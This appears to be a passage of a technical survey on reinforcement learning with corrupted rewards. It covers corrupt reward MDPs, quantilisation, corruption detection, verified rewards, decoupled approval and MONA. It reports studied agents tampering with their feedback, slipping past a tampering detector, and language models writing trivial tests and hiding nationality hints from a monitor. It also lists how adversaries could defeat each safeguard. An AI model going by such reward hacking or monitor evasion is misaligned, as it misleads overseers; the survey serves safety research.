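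Knowing something about the form of the corruption is more useful than knowing that it exists. For example, Altschuler and colleagues note that if the false values for every arm come from the same distribution, the observed medians still rank the arms in their true order.

### Corrupt reward MDPs

In the examples above, the adversary has to keep altering feedback. In a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), which the section on measuring corruption introduced, the error is part of the environment. Formally, Everitt and colleagues add one element to an MDP with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1, a corruption function f. If r(s) is the true reward in state s, the learner observes

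r̃(s) = f(s, r(s)).

In an uncorrupted state, f returns the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, so f returns 1 there whatever the true reward is.

The learner knows which state it is in but does not know r or f. The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret, measured in true rewards, across all environments the learner considers possible.

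### The No Free Lunch theorem for CRMDPs

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the learner can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

1. Take any environment with true rewards r and corruption function f. Construct a mirror environment with the same states, actions and transitions, but with true rewards r′(s) = 1 − r(s) and corruption function f′(s, x) = f(s, 1 − x). The mirror environment is also possible, because the rewards are evenly spaced and the learner has ruled nothing out.
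2. The observed reward in the mirror environment is f′(s, 1 − r(s)) = f(s, r(s)), the same as in the original. The policy therefore receives the same data and behaves in the same way in both.
3. In every state, the two true rewards add up to 1. If the policy earns G in the original environment, it earns T − G in the mirror environment.
4. Let M be the most and m the least that any policy can earn in the original environment. By step 3, the most that any policy can earn in the mirror environment is T − m.
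5. The regret of the policy is M − G in the original environment and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror environment.
6. These two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2.
7. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original environment. Choosing the original environment for which this is largest gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the robot can spend its time in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or baking in the kitchen, where it observes 0.8. In one possible world, the kitchen reward is correct and the shower's true reward is 0. In another, the shower reward is correct and the kitchen's true reward is 0.2. The table shows the regret over 1,000 steps.

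| Policy | Shower reward is false | Kitchen reward is false |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the shower | 800 | 0 |
| Always in the kitchen | 0 | 800 |
| Half of the time in each | 400 | 400 |

Every row adds up to 800, so no policy can guarantee less than 400.

The loss can exceed one half when there are more than two states. Suppose the learner can move from any of n states to any other in one step. At least one state then gets no more than 1/n of its steps on average. The observed rewards are consistent with any true rewards, so this state may be worth 1 and all the others 0, in which case the learner loses about 1 − 1/n per step. A learner that visits states at random does equally well, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

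### Why a corrupt state escapes a budget

The theorem allows any number of corrupt states, but one is enough to defeat the guarantees from earlier sections, which depend on the total corruption over time. The √T + C bound for MDPs, for example, is useful only when C is small compared with T, as when an adversary can falsify only a few thousand of a million rewards.

A corrupt state has no fixed corruption budget, since every visit adds to C. If its false reward attracts the learner, the learner keeps returning and C grows in proportion to T. The bound is then no better than the trivial bound that a learner can't lose more than 1 per step.

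An experiment by Everitt and colleagues shows this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and the rest gave 0.1. A standard Q-learning agent explored at random in 10% of its steps and otherwise moved towards the highest value it had estimated. Over a million steps, it observed an average reward of 0.923 but earned a true average of only 0.0085. The difference implies that it spent about 91% of its steps on the corrupt tile, so C was about 914,000 even though only 4% of the tiles were corrupt.

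Counting only the corruption in states the learner visits, as for a strong adversary, doesn't solve the problem. C would be small for a learner that avoided the corrupt tile, but the learner would have to know that the best-looking tile is the false one. If C also counts corruption in states the learner doesn't visit, as for a weak adversary, it grows by 1 at every step whatever the learner does.

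Repeated visits to a state help only if some of the observed rewards are correct. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), each observed reward is false with a fixed probability. At 5%, about 950 of 1,000 rewards from any state are correct, and a method that tolerates outliers can use them. In a CRMDP, by contrast, 1,000 visits to a corrupt state give the same false reward every time.

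### Few corrupt states in an easy environment

Limiting the number of corrupt states is therefore more natural than limiting C. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They reject the simpler assumption that observed and true rewards differ only slightly, because it fails in all their examples.

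They also make the environment easy, in three ways.

- The learner can get from any state to any other, so it can't become trapped.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High true rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

Everitt and colleagues admit that being able to stay anywhere is rare outside toy problems, but an easier environment makes a negative result stronger.

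One agent maximizes the observed reward. A second, Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible environment and allows for up to q corrupt states. It updates the prior with the rewards it observes and maximizes the expected true reward, so a false reward has no value to it in itself.

Their Theorem 16 shows that both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. For any number n of risky states, there is a set of easy environments with at most two corrupt states in which both agents' average regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step. This limit is 0.8 for five risky states and 0.99 for a hundred, even though at most 2% of the hundred are corrupt.

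In the construction, the learner can move to any risky state in one step. Rewards range from 1/n to 1 in steps of 1/n, and every safe state gives the minimum, 1/n. The table shows three possible worlds with five risky states. The observed rewards are the same in all three worlds.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward, no corruption | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
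| True reward, states 1 and 5 corrupt | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True reward, states 1 and 4 corrupt | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The agent that maximizes observed reward settles in state 5. If states 1 and 5 are corrupt, it earns 0.2 per step when it could have earned 1.

The Bayesian agent may be more cautious. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to the world without corruption and almost 40% to the world where states 1 and 5 are corrupt. The expected true reward is then about 0.68 in state 5 and 0.8 in state 4, so the agent settles in state 4. But it then loses 0.8 per step if states 1 and 4 are corrupt.

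The proof generalizes this example. Once the agent has visited every state, it gets no new evidence, so it settles on some favorite state. There are two cases.

- If the favorite has the lowest observed reward, the agent fails in the world without corruption, where the favorite is worth 1/n and some other state is worth 1.
- Otherwise, the agent fails in a world where the favorite is really worth 1/n and the state with the lowest observed reward is really worth 1. This world has two corrupt states, and high rewards are at least as common in it as among the observed rewards, so it meets all the assumptions.

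For the Bayesian agent, the theorem requires a condition on the prior. In at least one possible environment, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others after the agent has seen every observed reward. The proof places the corruption in that state. Everitt and colleagues show that, except in trivial cases, almost every prior satisfies this condition, and only some highly uniform priors fail.

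An agent that favors no state would do better. In the example, a learner that picks one of the five states at random and stays there earns at least 0.6 per step on average in every world that meets the assumptions, so its regret is at most 0.4. The next section covers quantilisation, which builds on this advantage of random choice, and feedback about states other than the current one.

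## What makes corrupted rewards learnable again

In the previous section, no learner could succeed because two possible worlds produced the same data. Most of the assumptions below give the learner some way to tell such worlds apart. Quantilisation instead limits the loss when the learner has to guess. Each approach has a drawback, and an adversary can sometimes attack the safeguard itself.

### Observing a state from elsewhere

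In the CRMDPs discussed so far, the learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state shows a false high reward, nothing the learner sees elsewhere contradicts it. Decoupled feedback lets the learner observe the rewards of other states too. In Everitt and colleagues' version, a learner in state s sees a randomly chosen state and a reward for it, or a blank if that reward is not observable from s. For example, the household robot could ask someone in the kitchen how much reward it should get for standing in the shower.

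Their simplest example has two states and rewards of 0 or 1, and the learner knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can give false rewards for both states, while an uncorrupted one gives only true rewards or blanks. Each pair in the table lists the reward of state 1, then state 2.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
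| Standard | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the learner can rule out any true rewards other than (0, 1), because they would mean that both states are corrupt. With standard feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), because each of the other pairs requires at most one false reward.

The general theorem guarantees that the learner can find every true reward in a finite expected number of steps if it can reach every state and each state meets one of two conditions.

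- The learner can observe the state's reward from at least one state that it knows to be safe.
- It can observe the reward from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt.

Under the first condition, the learner trusts the observation from the safe state. Under the second, it takes a majority vote of the observations. At most q of them are false, so more than q are true, and the true ones win the vote because they all agree. With ten states all observable from one another, the vote is correct if at most four are corrupt, whereas two corrupt states were enough to make both agents in the previous section fail.

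Everitt and colleagues also bound the learning time for a learner that moves at random. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route.

1. In any stretch of 2D steps, the learner happens to follow the best route to a given state with probability at least 1/A^(2D), where A is the number of actions. The route then reaches the state in time with probability at least 1/2. The expected time to reach the state is therefore at most 4D·A^(2D).
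2. Each visit reveals the reward of one random state out of S, so seeing a particular one takes S visits on average.
3. There are S² pairs of observing and observed states, which gives a total of at most 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps.

With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, this is about 2 × 10^10 steps, or eight months at a thousand steps per second. Random movement accounts for most of these steps. A learner given the transition probabilities could collect the same observations in several thousand steps.

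Once the learner knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary MDP, so its average regret per step can fall to zero. The paper proves that this also holds for the Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward, even though that agent did almost as badly as possible without decoupled feedback.

Several existing methods provide some decoupled feedback. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally carefully evaluates a situation, and can do so while the agent is back in the laboratory. Stories can describe almost any state and are available in many places. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers rewards from a human's actions, but these mainly reveal the value of states within easy reach. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can observe such actions in only one state, which may be corrupt, and it always sees the human choosing to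 stay. Either the human likes that state, or the sensor is faulty and the human keeps trying to leave. The agent cannot tell which, because it gets no observations from other states.

The majority vote fails if the adversary controls half of the observing states and makes them all report the same false reward. It also fails if the observations share a source. When one person evaluates every state and misjudges showers, the robot receives the same wrong evaluation of showers in every room. Everitt and colleagues say such errors need a different analysis, because their own assumption suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend only on where the learner is.

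### Quantilisation

A learner that has only ordinary rewards can still avoid relying on a single state by quantilising. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the good options instead of taking the one that looks best.

1. Move at random until every state has had at least one visit.
2. List the states whose observed reward is at least δ.
3. Pick one of them at random, with equal probabilities, go there and stay.

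The guarantee needs the easy environments of the previous section, in which high true rewards are common. If at most q of S states are corrupt, the list contains at least about (1 − δ)S states. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most q/((1 − δ)S), and any other state on the list gives a true reward of at least δ. A high threshold makes the good picks better but shortens the list, so that corrupt states make up a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/S), and the average regret per step is then at most

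1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

| Corrupt share q/S | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Picking a state at random, regardless of its observed reward, already keeps regret to at most 0.5 in these environments. The bound therefore improves on random choice only when fewer than about 8.6% of the states are corrupt.

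Randomness helps because the agent no longer has a single favorite state, which was the weakness of both agents in the previous section. If an agent picks at random from 32 states and one is corrupt, it loses everything in only one run out of 32 on average. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is fast on random lists but slow on certain others. Shuffling the list first protects against the slow cases but doesn't help if the list was already random. In the same way, quantilisation would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random. The guarantee is an average over runs, and in an unlucky run the agent stays in the corrupt state permanently.

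The kind of randomness matters too. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state with a slightly lower observed reward. A learner that occasionally takes a random action still ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead of the 100 actions, so it picks the good one half the time.

The experiments used the 25-tile grid from the previous section, which has one worthless corrupt tile, and varied the number of goal tiles worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column is what an agent would earn by choosing evenly between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. Softmax is a variant of Q-learning that picks actions with higher estimated values more often.

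| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent earned about what an even choice would give. With one goal tile it did much worse, and at δ = 0.8 its rewards imply that it spent about 93% of its time on the corrupt tile. The regret bound doesn't cover any of these grids, because the theorem requires at least half of the 25 tiles to be worth 0.5 or more, and at most 4 have high true rewards.

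In most environments the agent can't earn much by staying in one place. Choosing at random among high-reward policies would not be safe, because hundreds of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a general version that sorts policies into non-overlapping groups by the states that supply their reward. This version has to estimate the value of every policy, and the 25-tile grid with five actions has about 3 × 10^17 of them. They present it only as a theoretical device.

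Quantilisation also lowers the agent's reward when nothing is corrupt, since the agent deliberately passes up the best options. In the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so the paper estimates that an agent would have to give up about 20% of its observed reward to have many winning policies to choose from. An adversary can defeat the method by creating more false high-reward states, or by lowering the observed rewards of good states until the agent no longer includes them in its random choice. The method also requires the adversary to commit to its corruption before that choice. If the adversary could corrupt a state after the agent had settled there, randomness would give no protection, much as it gives none against the strong adversary in bandits.

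### Detecting isolated false rewards

False rewards are easier to spot if true rewards change gradually between nearby states. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the designer can supply a distance between any two states, and that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than this distance. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more, in which case at least one of those rewards is false. They also assume that corruption is "spiky", meaning that every corrupt state conflicts more seriously with the honest states than any honest state does with all the other states. Seriousness can be measured by the number of conflicts or by their total size.

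The algorithm sorts the states by how seriously they conflict with the rest, then marks them as corrupt one by one, starting with the worst, until it reaches a state that has no conflict with any unmarked state. Under the assumptions, it marks exactly the corrupt states.

One of the test environments is a five-by-five grid of tiles. The goal, in the top left corner, is worth 10, and the true reward falls to 6 along the bottom and right edges. The top right and bottom left corners are also worth 6, but their observed reward is 11. Two tiles conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than the number of steps between them. For example, the top right corner is one step from a tile worth 7, and their rewards differ by 4. Each false corner conflicts with eight honest tiles, while no honest tile conflicts with more than two others. The algorithm marks the two corners, and no conflicts remain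 among the other tiles.

The learner then replaces each false reward with the lowest value consistent with the uncorrupted tiles. For the top right corner this is 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be the true reward. Mancuso and colleagues prove that a learner using these replacements finds an optimal policy if some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state.

In this grid, a standard algorithm using the observed rewards earned a true reward of 48 per episode. The same algorithm with detection earned 64, as much as one given the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000. In a second grid, the best route runs through corrupt tiles, so the theorem does not apply. Detection still led to the best policy there, after about twice as many episodes as with true rewards.

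The main drawback is that the method needs a distance function on the same scale as the rewards. If the distances are too large, false rewards go unnoticed, and if they are too small, true rewards look false. The method also fails when true rewards have sharp peaks, because a tile truly worth 11 among tiles worth 6 would look just like a corrupt one. When the learner can't list all states in advance, the method needs the stronger assumption that the corruption stands out within every single trajectory.

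An adversary that knows the distance function can avoid detection by lying moderately. If the top right corner showed 7 instead of 11, it would not conflict with any other tile. That lie gains only 1, but an adversary that controls many neighboring tiles could raise their rewards step by step to build a smooth slope towards a worthless tile. The assumption of spiky corruption rules out both attacks, so the method suits sensor faults better than deliberate deception.

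### Verified rewards

In many applications the learner can spend extra resources to get a trustworthy observation, for example by auditing a sale or using a secure connection. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study a K-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a strong adversary that may alter every reward. In each round, the learner can choose to verify the reward and receive its true value.

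One simple algorithm, Secure-ETC (for explore-then-commit), verifies every reward while it searches for the best arm. Once it has identified that arm with an error probability of at most 1/T, it pulls it for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards. The adversary can't change the verified rewards, and changing the others has no effect. The expected regret is of order Σ log(T)/Δᵢ, as on clean data, and the expected number of verified rewards is of order Σ log(T)/Δᵢ².

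In the running example, where the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, a learner that explores by active arm elimination would typically verify about 11,000 pulls of each arm over a million rounds, or 2.2% of all rounds. Over a hundred million rounds, the total for both arms rises only from about 22,000 to 29,000, or 0.03% of the rounds. The paper also proves that no learner can restore logarithmic regret with fewer than order log T verified rewards. Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the run ends. Another algorithm, Secure-UCB, avoids this by not separating exploration from commitment, and it achieves the same orders of regret and verification.

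These results let the learner verify more rewards when the gaps are small. If the number of verified rewards is limited to N and the adversary is not limited at all, regret can be as large as order

T·√(K/N).

With N checks, the learner can't reliably detect gaps much smaller than √(K/N), and choosing the wrong arm at such a gap loses about that much reward in every round. Over T rounds, this gives regret of order T√(K/N). For two arms, a million rounds and 1,000 checks, the formula gives about 45,000. With 22,000 checks it gives 9,500, still well above the worst-case rate of 1,414 on clean data. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the lowest achievable total is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000.

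The learner can do better when the adversary has a limited budget C. Secure-BARBAR adds verification to the BARBAR algorithm from the section on bandits. It uses its B checks on the first B/K pulls of each arm and then limits how far an arm's observed average can differ from its verified average. Against a weak adversary, the part of its regret due to corruption is of order K·min{C, T/√(B/K)}, so it stops growing once C is large enough, unlike regret without verification. This cap is useful only with very many checks. With two arms and 20,000 checks, it is 2% of T before logarithmic factors, but these multiply it by about 55 if the proof allows failure probabilities of 1%, which makes the cap larger than T. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for strong adversaries, but the learner would have to know C.

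Verification is only as reliable as the channel that provides it. An adversary that can fake the verified rewards during exploration does more damage than before, because the learner then commits to the wrong arm and ignores all later rewards. A secure connection protects only against changes in transit. If the robot's dirt sensor is blocked, an encrypted reading from it is still false, so verification in a CRMDP requires an independent measurement.

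### Decoupled approval

Everitt and colleagues separate the state whose reward the learner observes from the state it is in. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the same idea to actions. Their learner receives approval, a supervisor's score for an action that already accounts for its later consequences, so the learner only tries to maximize the next score. At each step it draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from that answer.

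Suppose a learner can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the learner receives in that step. A learner that asks about the action it takes sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the learner uses decoupled approval and its policy tampers half the time. Half of all scores are then 10 too high, whichever action they are for. The average score is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the difference is still 1, which is correct.

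This assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the learner might ask about. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy update is then the same as without corruption. A version for Q-learning also learns the correct differences in value between actions, if it corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. But individual scores become noisier. In the example, tampering hides a difference of 1 by moving scores up or down by 5 around their average, so the learner needs many more scores.

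They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent received feedback through the positions of blocks that it could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
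| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone removed most of the tampering. An agent that maximizes only the next score gains nothing by seeking out the blocks, and it tampered only when it came across them on the way to an apple. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering. The agent trained on true rewards gained nothing from tampering, so its 6% tampering rate is probably due to accidental contact. The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and human supervisors would make more mistakes.

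The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent. Once the detector became part of the training signal, the agent being trained learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognizing tampering, so an agent can't get around it this way.

Decoupling has a different weakness, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions. Suppose tampering raises the score by 10 only when the question is about tampering. If the policy tampers with probability p, tampering gets an average score of 10p and working gets 1, so tampering looks better once p exceeds 0.1. Below that, the learner still moves away from tampering, and they suggest that guarantees may hold if such actions are rare enough. Decoupling gives no protection against an adversary that can choose what to corrupt, because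 the adversary can simply raise the score of one action.

### Approval for longer tasks

Language-model agents often carry out tasks in several steps, and an early step can make it easier to earn a false reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, builds on the idea of training an agent only on its immediate reward. The reward for each step includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later, but training never passes rewards from later steps back to earlier ones. The paper shows formally that the agent then has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinarily trained agent does.

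The paper compares the two kinds of training, using the same rewards for both.

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA it did not.
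- In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera in order to push two boxes into a hole instead of one. An agent trained to plan ahead blocked the camera, and a MONA agent did not.

The method is sensitive to the source of approval. A further experiment replaced the overseer's opinion of the agent's summary of the loan application with the score that a frozen copy of the model earned by deciding from that summary. The hints about nationality came back because they also helped the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, and not on what happens afterwards.

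MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss was too great for the systems of the time and recommended monitoring instead. MONA also doesn't prevent a model from earning false rewards in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The model also still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

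### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What must be true | What it guarantees | Main cost | How an adversary could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | Each state has a safe observer, or more than 2q observers | Regret per step falls to zero | Evaluations of states from elsewhere | Corrupt half of the observers, or their common source |
| Quantilisation | Few corrupt states, many states with high rewards | Regret per step of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/S))² | Passing up the best options | Add false high rewards, or corrupt a state after the agent chooses it |
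| Detecting isolated corruption | Known distance, gradual true rewards, corruption that stands out | An optimal policy, if one avoids the corrupt states | A suitable distance function | Tell small lies, or raise neighboring rewards gradually |
| Verified rewards (bandits) | The adversary can't alter the checks | Clean regret, of order log(T)/Δ per inferior arm | About log(T)/Δ² checks per inferior arm | Fake the checks |
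| Decoupled approval | Accurate approval, and tampering that raises all scores equally | Correct updates on average | Judging actions that the agent doesn't take | Raise the score of one action only |
| MONA | Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes | No incentive to prepare false rewards in later steps | Losing good strategies that the overseer can't foresee | Mislead the overseer about a single step |

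An adversary can defeat any safeguard in the table if it can corrupt what the guarantee assumes is reliable. But that is often something other than the reward signal. For example, someone who can falsify clicks on a website may have no access to its audits, and a short circuit in the shower has no effect on what people say in the kitchen.

Combining safeguards makes the adversary's task harder, although this has had little formal study. Mancuso and colleagues suggest using their bounds on the true reward to choose the states where a supervisor's check would most reduce the possible regret. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether quantilisation could help when feedback from other states nearly meets the 2q condition.
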